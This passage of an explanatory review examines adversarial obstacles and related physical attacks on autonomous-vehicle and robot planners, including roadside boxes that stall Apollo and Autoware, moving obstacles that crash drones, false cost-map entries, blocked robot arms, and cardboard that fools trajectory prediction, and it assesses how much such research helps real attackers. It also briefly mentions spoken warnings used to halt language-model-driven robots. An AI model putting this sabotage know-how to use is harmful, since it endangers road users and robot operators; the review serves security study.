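PlanFuzz tests the planner separately from the rest of the vehicle. In a moving car, braking changes the scene, and the planner might then change its decision. Wan and colleagues therefore ran closed-loop tests, in which the system's decisions move the vehicle and so change what it senses next. They simulated one flaw each from lane following, junctions and lane changing, using complete driving software that included perception and control.

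In the Autoware test, the simulated car detected two boxes well away from the lane and stopped about 10 m short of them. It was still there after half an hour, and the team concluded from the code that it would never move. Apollo waited at an empty junction because of parked bicycles. In the third test, the car stayed in its lane because another was following it, and so missed the best route to its destination. The team did not run closed-loop tests of the other six flaws, including the lane-width example from Apollo.

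A sudden stop can also endanger other people. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Wan, Shen and colleagues, presents a simulation in which roadside objects make Autoware brake sharply on a motorway exit ramp and another vehicle hits it from behind. One staged simulation can show that such a crash is possible, but not how likely it is, because that depends on how closely the next driver is following and how quickly they react.

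The researchers also tested one flaw with a real car. They marked out a lane 3.5 m wide in a car park and set up a cardboard box and a rubbish bin as obstacles. With objects at the edges of a lane that wide, Autoware's buffers leave only 1.1 m, about half the width of a car. For safety, a person drove the test vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ saloon with a lidar, along the lane throughout, although a caption in the press release from UC Irvine (2022) says that the course tested "the reactions of driverless cars". The team then ran Autoware's object detection and planner on the lidar data from these drives. In every recorded frame, the software detected both objects correctly and the planner decided to stop.

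The trial therefore shows that real lidar data can be good enough to trigger the flaw, which had been one doubt about the simulations. It doesn't show a car stopping, because the planner's decisions never reached the brakes. Successive frames from one drive are also very similar, so a stop decision in every frame is weaker evidence than the same result at several sites would be. The trial tested only Autoware, the more cautious of the two systems, and Wan and colleagues did not reproduce any of the Apollo flaws with a real vehicle.

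### Commercial cars and newer software

The researchers had no commercial driving system to test. They argue that Apollo and Autoware are reasonable substitutes, since both can run a real car on public roads and Baidu was already operating a robotaxi service in China. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) reports that dozens of Baidu's test vehicles had driven about 68,000 km with an earlier version of Apollo's planner. That version may not have used the same buffers.

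The case for Autoware as a substitute is weaker. The Autoware Foundation, which maintains the software, says the tested generation's packages had very low test coverage and that nobody had clearly defined the situations it was supposed to handle. The foundation's *Autoware.AI* page announced that support for that generation would end by the end of 2022, in favour of a rewritten system. So the two Autoware flaws are evidence about software that its own developers found inadequate and have since replaced. LG also suspended active development of the simulator in January 2022, according to minutes published by the Autoware Foundation (2022).

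Apollo had reached version 10.0 by January 2025. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*, found that both Apollo and the newer Autoware still choose between programmed scenarios and apply written traffic rules. The general design that PlanFuzz tested therefore survived in open-source software, although individual buffers and thresholds may have changed. Baidu had at least considered an alternative to a fixed buffer before the PlanFuzz study appeared. *Parallel obstacle buffer system for path planning* (Zhu, 2023), a patent Baidu applied for in May 2020, describes planning with a range of buffer distances, but doesn't show whether Apollo adopted the method.

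Later tests also found Apollo stopping for no good reason. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports that in simulation Apollo sometimes stopped during a lane change and blocked the vehicle approaching from behind. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested version 7.0 in 20,635 simulated scenes, each with one other vehicle. It recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced to 15 underlying problems. In five of these, which accounted for 156 cases, the only hazard was the car standing still for too long.

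One such standstill began with a failed lane change near a stop sign. Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall across the road, and it ignores the wall once the car may proceed. Here, the front of the car had already crossed the stop line when the planner calculated a new route. The planner no longer identified the stop sign, so it had no procedure for passing the wall and the car stayed behind it permanently. In another case, the planner rejected a lane change because the centres of the two lanes were 3.88 m apart and its limit was 3.8 m. Like the 40 cm buffer, this fixed limit kept the car from moving because of a difference of a few centimetres.

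Kim and colleagues produced these failures without an attacker, and their scenes had no boxes or bicycles at the roadside. Their results make it more plausible that overcaution persisted in Apollo's planner after version 6.0. But Kim and colleagues did not retest the nine flaws, so it is unclear which, if any, remain in the current version.

Learned planners differ even more from the planners PlanFuzz tested. They may have no hand-written branch that compares a gap with the width of a car, and without such branches PlanFuzz has no distance to measure. Wan and colleagues suggest instead using the learned model's gradient, which measures how small changes in the scene would alter the model's output. The planning invariants would carry over more easily because they describe how a car should behave on the road, however its software makes decisions.

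## How calculated obstacles delay or defeat path planners

PlanFuzz found flaws in how a car chooses between going and stopping, but path planning can also fail because of how planners search for a route. Even a small map allows far more routes than a computer could check one by one, so every planner takes shortcuts in its search, and an attacker can look for an obstacle that makes a particular shortcut work badly. The result depends on the type of planner and the room available. In published experiments, simulated drones flew into walls, a walking robot took a longer route, and robot arms found no path at all.

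### Obstacles that make the sums harder

Planners for drones often work by optimisation, the step-by-step improvement of a rough trajectory. A program called a solver adjusts the trajectory to bring down its score on a cost function, in which a lower number means a better flight. Vemprala and Kapoor, two researchers at Microsoft, attacked planners of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*. They wrote the cost as

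f(x, a) = w₁ × J₁(x) + w₂ × J₂(x, a)

where x is the trajectory and a stands for things the robot cannot control, such as the positions of obstacles. J₁ is the smoothness term, which is high when the flight is jerky. J₂ is the collision term, which rises as the trajectory comes too close to an obstacle. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts. Only the planner chooses x, but anyone who moves an obstacle changes a, and with it the function that the solver is trying to minimise. The attacker never has to touch the software.

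A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a drone is heading towards a pillar and the planner can only shift the middle of the path sideways, by y metres. If the pillar stands a metres to one side of the straight line, the cost might be

f(y) = y² + 5 × exp(−(y − a)²)

The first term penalises the bend and the second penalises closeness to the pillar. When the pillar is dead ahead (a = 0), the paths with the lowest total penalty swing about 1.3 m to the left or right. But the two sides are equally good, so the slope at the straight path is exactly zero. A solver that starts there has no direction to move in and may return the path through the pillar. If the pillar stands 10 cm to one side, the slope is about 1 and the solver moves the path away from the pillar.

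An obstacle can also slow the solver without trapping it. The cost is like a landscape, and the solver walks downhill. In a round valley it soon reaches the bottom. In a long ravine with steep sides and an almost level floor, it has to take short steps to avoid bouncing from wall to wall, and short steps along a level floor achieve little. The condition number measures how bad the ravine is:

κ = λ_max / λ_min

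Here λ_max and λ_min are the landscape's curvatures in its steepest and gentlest directions, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the cost function's second derivatives. In the simplest downhill method, with steps scaled to 1/λ_max, each step multiplies the remaining error in the gentle direction by 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 10, the error falls to 1 per cent of its starting value in 44 steps. If κ is 1,000, that takes about 4,600 steps, and a drone that has to replan in flight may not have time for them. The solvers in the experiments estimate the curvature as they go, so they are less affected, but Vemprala and Kapoor expected a high condition number to slow them too.

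An attacker would therefore like to put the obstacle where κ is highest, but κ depends on the planner's cost function, which an outsider can't normally see. Vemprala and Kapoor instead had their attacker measure how sharply the target turned away from its course, on the theory that a sharp turn is a sign of a badly conditioned problem. They first built a statistical model of how the turn depended on the obstacle's position. Then they found a much faster rule of thumb that gave similar answers, which was to move the obstacle in the direction the target was already swerving. If the drone bends left to avoid a pillar on its right, the obstacle moves left as well.

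So this obstacle has to keep moving. The experiments, run in simulation with simplified motion, used a second robot as the obstacle. It was no faster than the target but had access to the map and the target's position at every moment. The target used one of two open-source planners for four-rotor drones, Loco or Fast, and Fast was tested with two different solvers. Each had to make 100 crossings of a map crowded with obstacles.

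| Planner and solver | Weight on collisions | Reached the goal, no attacker | Reached the goal, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% |
| Loco, BFGS | Raised | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Raised | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Raised | 100% | 44% |

Nearly all the failures were collisions with the fixed obstacles on the map. The attacking robot seldom touched its target and could still affect the solver from some distance away. When the attacker flew in a random straight line instead, the target still reached its goal 90 per cent of the time, so the attacker's choice of position caused most of the failures.

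It is less clear that the condition number caused the failures. In Loco it occasionally jumped to very high values during attacks. In one sample trial, 40 per cent of Loco's replanning steps and 30 per cent of Fast's took more iterations than either planner had ever needed without an attacker. But on a second map with plenty of open space, the same attack raised the number of iterations and caused hardly any collisions. Vemprala and Kapoor attribute the failures on the crowded map partly to local minima, meaning bad trajectories that no small adjustment can improve. A drone squeezed between a wall and another robot may fail whatever the condition number is.

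The crashes also depend on the fact that the simulated target followed whatever trajectory the solver produced in each round of planning, even one that passed through a wall. A drone with a separate safety check might reject such a path and hover, which would turn many of these collisions into stops.

Giving collisions more weight raised the drones' success rate under attack from between 10 and 16 per cent to about 50 per cent. The extra caution helped because these drones had been crashing, whereas Apollo and Autoware failed by standing still.

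Vemprala and Kapoor regarded the weakness as a general property of step-by-step optimisation, and suggested using neural networks or planners that choose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres. But Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) point out in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* that neural planners are hard to inspect, so someone who tampers with one before delivery can hide a behaviour in it. Once triggered, that behaviour might send a delivery robot to the wrong address or keep it circling until the battery runs down.

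### The longest detour

A\* searches a grid square by square rather than improving a rough path. For each square it reaches, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the distance still to go, then explores the square with the lowest total next. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path A\* finds has the lowest cost of any path on the map.

That reliability makes the planner easy to predict. Szvoren and colleagues' attack program ran A\* with the robot's own map, position and goal to learn which path the robot would take. It then placed an imaginary obstacle at each point on the path in turn, ran A\* again, and kept the position that gave the longest detour. There was little reason to test points away from the path, since an obstacle there would leave the original route open and A\* would still choose it.

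Suppose the shortest route is 20 m long and crosses an open floor before passing through a doorway. An obstacle on the open floor adds perhaps half a metre. An obstacle in the doorway forces the robot to go through the loading bay instead, which makes the route 34 m long, so the program places the obstacle in the doorway. The real program also placed its obstacles mostly in narrow passages and at corners.

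Running A\* once for every step of the path takes time, so the program did its calculations while the robot was moving to avoid a suspicious pause at the start. Sometimes it finished after the robot had passed the chosen spot, or picked a poor position. Szvoren and colleagues counted 91.3 per cent of the simulated attacks as successful.

The simulated robot was a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled machine common in teaching and research. It drove from the middle of a warehouse to each of 23 goals, three times undisturbed and three times under attack. The attack delayed it by 17.8 seconds on average, or 36 per cent. The delay did not grow with the distance to the goal, which is roughly what one would expect if the delay depends on the nearest way round the obstacle, since that can be just as long on a short trip.

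The team then ran the attack on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, on three small maps. As in the simulation, the obstacle existed only in the robot's cost map.

| Test | Mean delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse, 23 goals | 17.78 s | 36.01% |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% |
| Real robot, turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% |
| Real robot, T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% |
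| Real robot, all three maps | 3.95 s | 32.49% |

These figures do not match the paper's abstract, which describes the real-world delays as "even more pronounced" than the simulated ones. The real-world delays were smaller on average, both in seconds and as a percentage, and only the tunnel exceeded the simulation in percentage terms. The delay on the turn was a quarter of a second on a trip of about 13 seconds. With only three runs with the attack and three without, that could easily be chance variation in how a legged robot walks. The abstract also says that every attack rerouted the robot, but the paper's discussion of the T-shaped wall says the robot was "not fully redirected" there. The reported success rate was 100 per cent on all three maps, so an attack must have counted as successful even without a worthwhile delay.

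The tunnel result is more convincing because the only other way through was long, but the total delay was still only ten seconds. A similar percentage delay would matter on an hour-long delivery round, but it would require the robot to have equally few alternatives along most of the round, and a single obstacle can lengthen a route at only one place.

A real box in the same doorway would force the same detour but might delay the robot less. Szvoren and colleagues found that a robot loses less time when it learns of an obstacle early, since it can choose another route before it reaches the blocked place and has to turn back. A robot's scanner may detect a real box from across the room, while a false entry can appear in the map at any moment. But if the robot also uses its laser scans to clear obstacles from its map, a false obstacle might vanish as soon as the scanner has a clear view of the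 floor.

Szvoren and colleagues conclude that robots need more resilient planning algorithms. But any algorithm that finds the shortest path on the map would have made the same detour.

### Robot arms that find no path

Even a grid is impractical for a robot arm. For an arm with seven joints, a grid with only 20 values for each joint angle would have 20⁷ (1.28 billion) cells. Planners for arms therefore sample positions at random. RRT, one of the best known, grows a tree of collision-free positions outwards from the start until a branch reaches the goal. These planners usually find a path quickly if there is plenty of room. If they don't find one, they can't prove that none exists, so they run until their time limit.

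An attacker can exploit that limit without closing every path. For example, all the paths to the goal might pass through one narrow region, and the planner might have time to sample 10,000 random positions. If the region takes up a thousandth of the arm's possible positions, the chance that every sample misses it is about 1 in 22,000. If an extra object shrinks the region to a hundred-thousandth, that chance rises to about 90 per cent, even though a path still exists. Real planners sample more cleverly, but they still have difficulty with narrow passages.

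*Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi, Du and Brandao, ICRA 2024) describes two attacks of this general kind. Their laboratory, Civic and Responsible AI, summarises both in *RAI and Robotics*, its list of publications. A planner failure attack changes the physical surroundings so that the planner finds no solution. A blindspot attack makes the planned path run into something the robot's sensors can't see, either because another object hides it or because it is outside their field of view.

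With subtle changes to the scene, the first attack made the planner fail 95 per cent of the time, and the second made its path collide 90 per cent of the time. Both figures apply to planning problems that the researchers generated with an existing benchmark tool. They show how badly a planner can do when someone has tuned the scene against it, but not how often a factory arm would fail.

The blindspot attack succeeds only if the planner treats unseen space as empty. A planner could instead treat that space as blocked, or look again from another angle before moving. Treating it as blocked would make the planner reject many safe motions in a cluttered workspace, where the arm itself often hides part of the view. Looking again takes time but seems better for an arm with a movable camera.

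Planner failure attacks have no such obvious remedy, but they may be less general than a figure of 95 per cent suggests. As Tang and colleagues describe it, Wu and colleagues' method repeatedly runs a planner and adjusts the obstacle's position based on how the planner performs. The resulting obstacle may work only against that planner. The method runs RRT internally, and when Tang and colleagues used it to place one small box in a simulated table-top scene, a different planner, PRM\*, still found a path nearly every time.

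Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how failure is defined. In Wu and colleagues' attack, the arm had to reach one exact position at one exact angle. But a gripper can pick up a mug from many directions and at several points. If an obstacle blocks one grip, a planner that accepts any good grip can use another, but a planner given only the blocked grip as its target fails. Tang and colleagues therefore counted the task as failed only if the arm could not reach any acceptable position.

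Their own program, which runs no planner, first samples 15,000 collision-free positions of the arm and records which small cubes of space the arm fills in each one. It gives more weight to positions with room to spare and good freedom of movement, producing a heat map of the space the arm is most likely to need. For a particular task, the program then adds boxes one at a time, placing each where it covers the most remaining heat. The heat map only approximates the paths the arm could take, so the boxes can cover most of the heat and still leave a usable route along the edge of the workspace. The program therefore can't predict whether an attack will succeed.

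Engineers can also use this kind of search to find out how to clear a path. In a 2024 paper, Liu and Brandao described a program for users whose robot has just failed to find a path. It identifies which objects are blocking the way and how far they would have to move for the task to become possible. One version was 4,000 times faster than the other but had a slightly lower success rate.

### A parked car that seems about to move

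A self-driving car must predict where nearby road users are going so that it can plan around them. Many driving systems do this in a stage between perception and planning, which predicts each road user's path from its last few positions and headings. If another car's predicted path crosses the planned path, the planner brakes or steers away.

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* that pieces of cardboard near a parked car can mislead trajectory prediction. The lidar measures the cardboard correctly, but the extra laser points distort the box that a learned detection model draws around the parked car. The box may shift by up to about a metre or point in a different direction, which the prediction model can treat as a sign that the car is pulling out.

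This attack is a borderline case of an adversarial obstacle. The object is real and in plain view, but the fault is in how the software recognises the car beside it, and a better detector might fix that without any change to the planner.

The effect of an error depends on its timing. The two prediction models tested use five successive positions of the parked car. The researchers altered one position at a time and measured the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the self-driving car's planned path. For a model called Trajectron++, the distance was normally 6.3 m. An error in the oldest position reduced it only to 6.1 m, but an error in the newest reduced it to 2.7 m, because the model relies most on the latest position. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the view from a single point on the road, and the victim's speed on arrival there matters much less.

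Lou and colleagues' program first looked for an error in the newest position and heading that would make the two paths cross, then searched for places where small objects would produce roughly that error. They tested it on 100 recorded street scenes with a parked vehicle, adding simulated objects to the laser data and varying the approaching car's speed. With up to 2,000 queries to the driving software, the method reached what the paper calls a collision rate of 63 per cent.

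In 63 per cent of cases, the false path predicted for the parked car crossed the self-driving car's planned path. No car hit anything, but a predicted crossing gives the planner a reason to react. To see how it reacted, the researchers compared its plans with and without the objects, this time with a limit of 100 queries. More than half of the 400 plans changed enough to count as a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. The thresholds were fairly low, however. A plan that ended just over 2 m short of the original counted as a sudden brake, but that could be anything from a touch on the pedal to an emergency stop, depending on how quickly the car had to lose those 2 m.

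The team also tested the attack on a road, with a Tesla parked at the side and two sheets of white card on tripods beside it. A test car with a lidar drove past at 5 or 10 km/h. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 passes with the cards in the calculated places, and in none of 10 with the cards in random places. As in the car-park test of Autoware, the driving software did not control the car. The researchers ran the software later on the recorded sensor data, and counted a success if the planned path had moved by more than a metre on average.

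The result was sensitive to small changes. When the researchers moved each card 10 cm from its calculated position, the attack worked in three of five passes, and at 30 cm it worked in one of five. When the test car drove a metre to the left or right of its expected line, the attack worked in five of ten passes. The speeds were also close to walking and jogging pace, so the trial provides little evidence about a car in ordinary traffic.

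The attack was also limited because Lou and colleagues assumed the attacker had full access to the victim's detection, tracking and prediction models. When they calculated the positions with one prediction model and tested them against another, the collision rate was at most 31 per cent.

Earlier work also found that small perception errors can have large effects on a plan. Sadeghi (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such errors in CARLA, a driving simulator. The search found scene descriptions that would score well on the usual measures of perception quality but still made two different planners fail in city and motorway driving. These failures were isolated among the possible inputs, which suggests that an attacker would have to cause precise perception errors to trigger them. A developer who judged the perception system by its average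 accuracy would probably miss these failures.

Before the cardboard attack, most attacks on prediction required the attacker to drive a second car along a precisely calculated path, which is hard to do in traffic. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, 2025) is one later study of attacks on prediction.

### Robots that navigate by language

Some newer robots use a language model, or a model that handles both images and text, to decide where to go. Most attacks on them use words or altered images. In 2026, for example, Steinberg and Gal halted a robot with spoken warnings, without needing an object in its way.

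Such a model can also choose a bad path without any attacker. In a 2026 study listed by Civic and Responsible AI, Wu, Zhang and Brandao tested whether four image-and-text models could judge a robot's possible motions against a user's wishes, such as how far to stay from an object or what style of path to follow. The best, Qwen2.5-VL, was right 71.4 per cent of the time without extra training, and a smaller version reached 75 per cent with some extra training. GPT-4o did worse. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so current ones may make far fewer mistakes. But a robot that relied on the tested models would have misjudged at least a quarter of such choices, and an attacker might have needed only to find out which ones in order to delay it.

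## How much the published attacks help a real attacker

A calculated obstacle helps an attacker only if an ordinary one would not do the same job. Sceptics say an ordinary one would, since anyone can stand in front of a car. Comparing objects placed by calculation with objects placed at random is the most direct way to check.

### Five boxes on a table

Tang and colleagues made that comparison with a simulated seven-jointed arm at a cluttered table. They added one, three or five boxes, each 5 cm wide, and gave a planner five seconds to find a path. They tested three sampling planners, RRT, PRM\* and BKPIECE, in three scenes and ran each setting 500 times. As a baseline, they also placed boxes using the older method of Wu and colleagues. The table shows how often the planners found a path, averaged over the nine combinations of scene and planner.

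| Number of boxes | Random placement | Wu and colleagues' method | Tang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Three | 85% | 72% | 46% |
| Five | 85% | 53% | 0% |

Random boxes made almost no difference, since five were no worse for the planners than one. The published results don't include a failure rate for scenes without boxes, but it was probably similar. If so, the planners failed in about one attempt in seven for reasons unrelated to any attack.

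A single calculated box had a modest effect, which varied widely between scenes. In the third scene it cut PRM\*'s success rate to 71 per cent, but in the first the same planner did almost as well with a calculated box (80.6 per cent) as with a random one (81.0 per cent). With five calculated boxes, no planner found a path in any scene. Random placement needed between 39 and 93 boxes on average to achieve the same.

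So calculation greatly helps an attacker who can use only a few very small objects, but the test doesn't show whether it helps one who can use a large object.

### A blocked workspace or a weak planner?

With five boxes on the table, either the arm had no path to its goal or the planners failed to find one. The results suggest that the boxes blocked every path. All three planners failed, although they search in different ways, and their success rates fell suddenly. In the second scene, RRT found a path in 59 per cent of attempts with three boxes and in none with five, as one would expect if the last two boxes closed the remaining gap. If so, the nine success rates of zero reflect just three blocked scenes, because every planner must fail where no path exists.

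But all three planners sample at random and have trouble with narrow passages, and the remaining paths narrowed as the boxes were added. The time limit matters too, because zero successes in 500 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of half a per cent. At that rate, a robot that kept trying for ten minutes would make 120 attempts and have a 45 per cent chance of finding a path. Longer runs would have settled the question easily, but Tang and colleagues don't report any.

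They also tested two learned systems, OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Both failed every time with five boxes, often in a worse way than a conventional planner, which reports that it found no path and leaves the arm still. The learned systems slowed down near a box, drifted into it and then got stuck or swung back and forth. On a real arm with a conventional planner, three or five boxes consistently kept the planner from finding a path and the arm stopped safely, though the paper doesn't give the number of attempts.

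Calculation probably helps an attacker most against a robot arm, because a person looking at the table can't easily tell which few centimetres of space its seven joints will need. On a road, an obstacle's effect often depends on the width it leaves for the car, which anyone who knows the planner's rule can work out by subtraction. Boxes could trigger the Autoware flaw that Wan and colleagues found from more than 80 cm outside a narrow lane, and their exact position along the road hardly mattered.

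On the road, calculation matters more when an attack depends on the quirks of a particular model. For example, the cards that Lou and colleagues put beside a parked Tesla never worked in random positions.

### What each attack requires

An attacker may need much more to prepare an attack than to carry it out.

| Attack | Needed to prepare it | Needed to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside objects that stop a car (Wan and colleagues) | The planner's source code and recorded drives | Boxes, parked bicycles or another vehicle |
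| Moving obstacle that makes drones crash (*Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*) | The map | A second robot and the target's position at every moment |
| False obstacle that delays a robot (Szvoren and colleagues) | The map, the robot's position and its goal | Malicious software on the robot, or interception of its messages |
| Objects that defeat an arm's planner (Wu and colleagues) | The scene and a planner to run repeatedly | Objects in the workspace |
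| Boxes that block an arm (Tang and colleagues) | The arm's dimensions and joints, and a view of the table and task | A few small boxes in the workspace |
| Cards that make a parked car seem to move (Lou and colleagues) | The victim's detection, tracking and prediction models | Two cards beside the parked car |
| Cone on a bonnet (San Francisco protesters) | Nothing | A traffic cone |

The two columns differ most for roadside objects. Finding a flaw with PlanFuzz requires the planner's code, but putting two boxes beside a road does not. Publishing a flaw therefore spares an attacker the difficult step, though only for the planners tested. A reader who wants to stop a commercial robotaxi learns that planners can be too cautious about roadside objects, but not which objects will stop that car or how close they must be.

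The reader would have to find this out by trial and error. Random placement was quick in PlanFuzz's tests because a computer could try one scene after another. On a street, the reader would have to wait for a car to pass to test each placement, and the car's cameras could record the attempt.

The attack on the cost map is harder to start but easy to plan. Szvoren and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the map, because robots usually work in the same place every day. They also allow for a physical obstacle, which would not require malicious software. But an employee who knows the building well enough to supply the map probably also knows which doorway has no good alternative, and could block it with a pallet without running A\*.

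Tang and colleagues' attack requires the least technical access, since the dimensions of robot arms are public. However, the attacker has to see the workspace and reach into it, and a person who can do that can usually press the emergency stop.

### From a fooled component to a whole vehicle

Even when an attacker meets all the requirements, the effect may disappear in a complete vehicle. Research on stop signs showed this first. Several teams had made camera software overlook a sign by attaching printed patterns to it, but they counted a success whenever the software missed the sign in a single image. In *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested two well-known attacks of this kind in a closed loop at ordinary speeds, and neither made the car break a traffic rule or crash.

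*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by the same UC Irvine group, tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The researchers filmed printed full-size stop signs at distances from 45 m down to 4 m and fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator. The strongest attack had a success rate of 71 per cent against its detector, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign.

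The attacks mostly worked at distances where the car did not yet need to see the sign. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to brake. Between 20 m and 15 m from the sign, one of the detectors still recognised it in 90.4 per cent of images despite the attack. The car covers those 5 m in 0.37 seconds. If the software checks ten images a second, it gets at least three chances, and the probability that it misses the sign every time is about

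0.096³ ≈ 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand, assuming that the misses are independent.

The printed pattern also accounted for little of the 71 per cent miss rate. The detector could not recognise even an unaltered sign from beyond 20 m. Over the same distances, it missed the unaltered sign an average of 66 per cent of the time, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and how large the sign appears to an approaching camera, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. An attacker could therefore use a closed-loop study to learn why an attack fails and how to make it work.

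In the group's next study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used published attacks to try to hide traffic signs from four car models on sale in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

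One likely reason is that many of these cars remember a sign from the moment they detect it until they have passed it. Suppose the software has n chances to recognise a sign, and an attack fools it with probability p at each one. If the chances are independent, then

probability of hiding a real sign throughout = pⁿ

probability of making a false sign register = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

It can be much easier to add something that a car will react to than to hide something it ought to see. If the software has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as the car passes, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time will hide it throughout in only 12 per cent of passes. A false sign that fools the software 10 per cent of the time will register at least once in 88 per cent of passes.

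*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, found that coloured patches on the road could stop a car more reliably than they could steer it. The researchers calculated the patches for a road surface in the CARLA simulator and tested them against three open-source driving systems. Stopping patches worked against all three. In the one system where the researchers also tried a patch of random noise, the car drove on. Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane also misled the learned models, but the cars stayed on course. In one system, fixed rules compared the model's intended direction with the GPS route and overrode it. When the researchers switched those rules off, the car left its lane. In another, the car held its course even without the rules, probably because of the way its controller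 worked.

Driving software often has a second check on dangerous manoeuvres but may have none on unnecessary stops, which makes the warning by Wan and colleagues more plausible. The patches are a weaker threat. An attacker needs the camera model's parameters to calculate them, and the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch. The three systems relied on cameras without lidar, and as far as the researchers knew, no real vehicle used these systems.

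Some attacks have effects beyond a single component. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack in which road patches made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

There is little evidence on newer learned planners. *AD²* (2026) describes closed-loop research on attacks against them as very limited. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons before it acts. Attacks on the planned trajectory succeeded in 72 per cent of closed-loop trials with the first version and 48 per cent with the second. Attempts to suppress the model's reasoning altogether never worked. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that patches suitable for printing were much weaker than direct changes to the image data. The patches reduced one planner's performance by at most 3.3 per cent, though the researchers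 attribute this to the limits of the patch rather than the planner's robustness. None of these attacks used an ordinary object that the sensors measured correctly, so they are only indirect evidence about boxes.

A stronger test would apply the same disturbance first to the software and then to a car on the street. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) did this for other disturbances, testing the driving model alone, then with the vehicle's hardware in the loop, and finally in a car on a public road, though it used only one car and one route. Wan and colleagues did not reach the last stage, because a person drove their real car.

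### Why a cardboard box is harder to dismiss

Zhang and colleagues use their review of sensor attacks to explain why so many would fail in a complete vehicle. Most of their reasons do not apply to a real box used as an obstacle.

Many cars combine several sensors, so an attack that deceives the camera may fail because the lidar still measures the scene correctly. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four against such a combination. A box is visible to both sensors, so combining them only makes its detection more reliable.

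Sensor attacks also tend to need precise aim, and often have to keep working from one image to the next while the car moves. The roadside boxes could be placed far less precisely, at least against Autoware. They also stay in place, so once the car has stopped, the scene doesn't change and the planner keeps making the same decision.

Other limits apply to attacks with boxes as well as lasers. A complete driving system may contain safeguards that a simplified test leaves out. Apollo, for example, may not predict movement for a stationary object, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that the cards beside a parked car would affect Apollo. Attacks on planning also depend heavily on the map, the traffic rules and the planner's rules of thumb. An attacker can look for a street narrow enough to trigger Apollo's lane-width flaw, but that doesn't help against a planner without the flaw. Since the review leaves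 out cars driven by a single large learned model, it offers little guidance on how a Waymo taxi would respond.

### Stopping one machine

This research barely helps someone who only wants to make a car or robot stop. The San Francisco protesters used a traffic cone, and the man in Denver used his own car.

Robots that take spoken instructions may be even easier to stop, because an attacker can think of a warning such as "stop immediately" without any calculation. The spoken warnings that Steinberg and Gal used were only one to five tokens long (a token is a word-sized piece of text that a language model processes).

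### Stopping it without looking like an attack

Published research is more useful to an attacker who wants the stop to look like an accident. Few people would guess that a bicycle parked off the road could hold a car at an empty junction. An attacker could learn this from Wan and colleagues' paper, and it would help substantially against a vehicle running one of the tested versions of Apollo.

The published attacks give someone targeting a commercial fleet an idea to try, but not a reliable method. Other sources offer similar help. The video of a Waymo car stuck beside traffic cones shows a commercial planner apparently failing on a real street, and an imitator could learn as much from it as from Apollo's code. Such videos and published flaws may both be out of date within months.

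Most of the other physical attacks would look odd. Lou and colleagues stood their cards on tripods. Tang and colleagues' method doesn't require a box to rest on the table, and in their test with a real arm they mounted the boxes rigidly to hold them in position. The attack on drones needs a second robot to stay close to the target. Bystanders can't see a false entry in a cost map, but in the published tests it caused only short delays.

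### Stopping many machines

Tang and colleagues needed about 21 minutes to prepare their heat map for an arm, and could then calculate box positions for each new task in 1.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues' method took about 20 minutes for every task. Faster calculation does little to help a saboteur attack many arms, because they still have to carry boxes to each one.

Cars in a fleet often share software, which slightly extends the reach of a roadside attack. If a planner has a flaw, the same two boxes could stop one car after another until somebody moves them, and similar boxes could work on other suitable streets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could inject false objects into the sensors instead of using roadside boxes. This would leave nothing on the road, but the attacker would need equipment that can deceive a passing car and would again face the problems of aim and timing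 that a real box avoids.

Attacks that use sound or software have fewer physical limits. A spoken warning could reach every robot within earshot, and Steinberg and Gal describe their attack as cheap and scalable. Malicious software could also spread false obstacles to many robots, but the published method of placing them is simple enough for a competent programmer to work out without help. Getting into the robots is the difficult part, and a paper that showed how to do that would help an attacker far more than one about where to put the obstacle.

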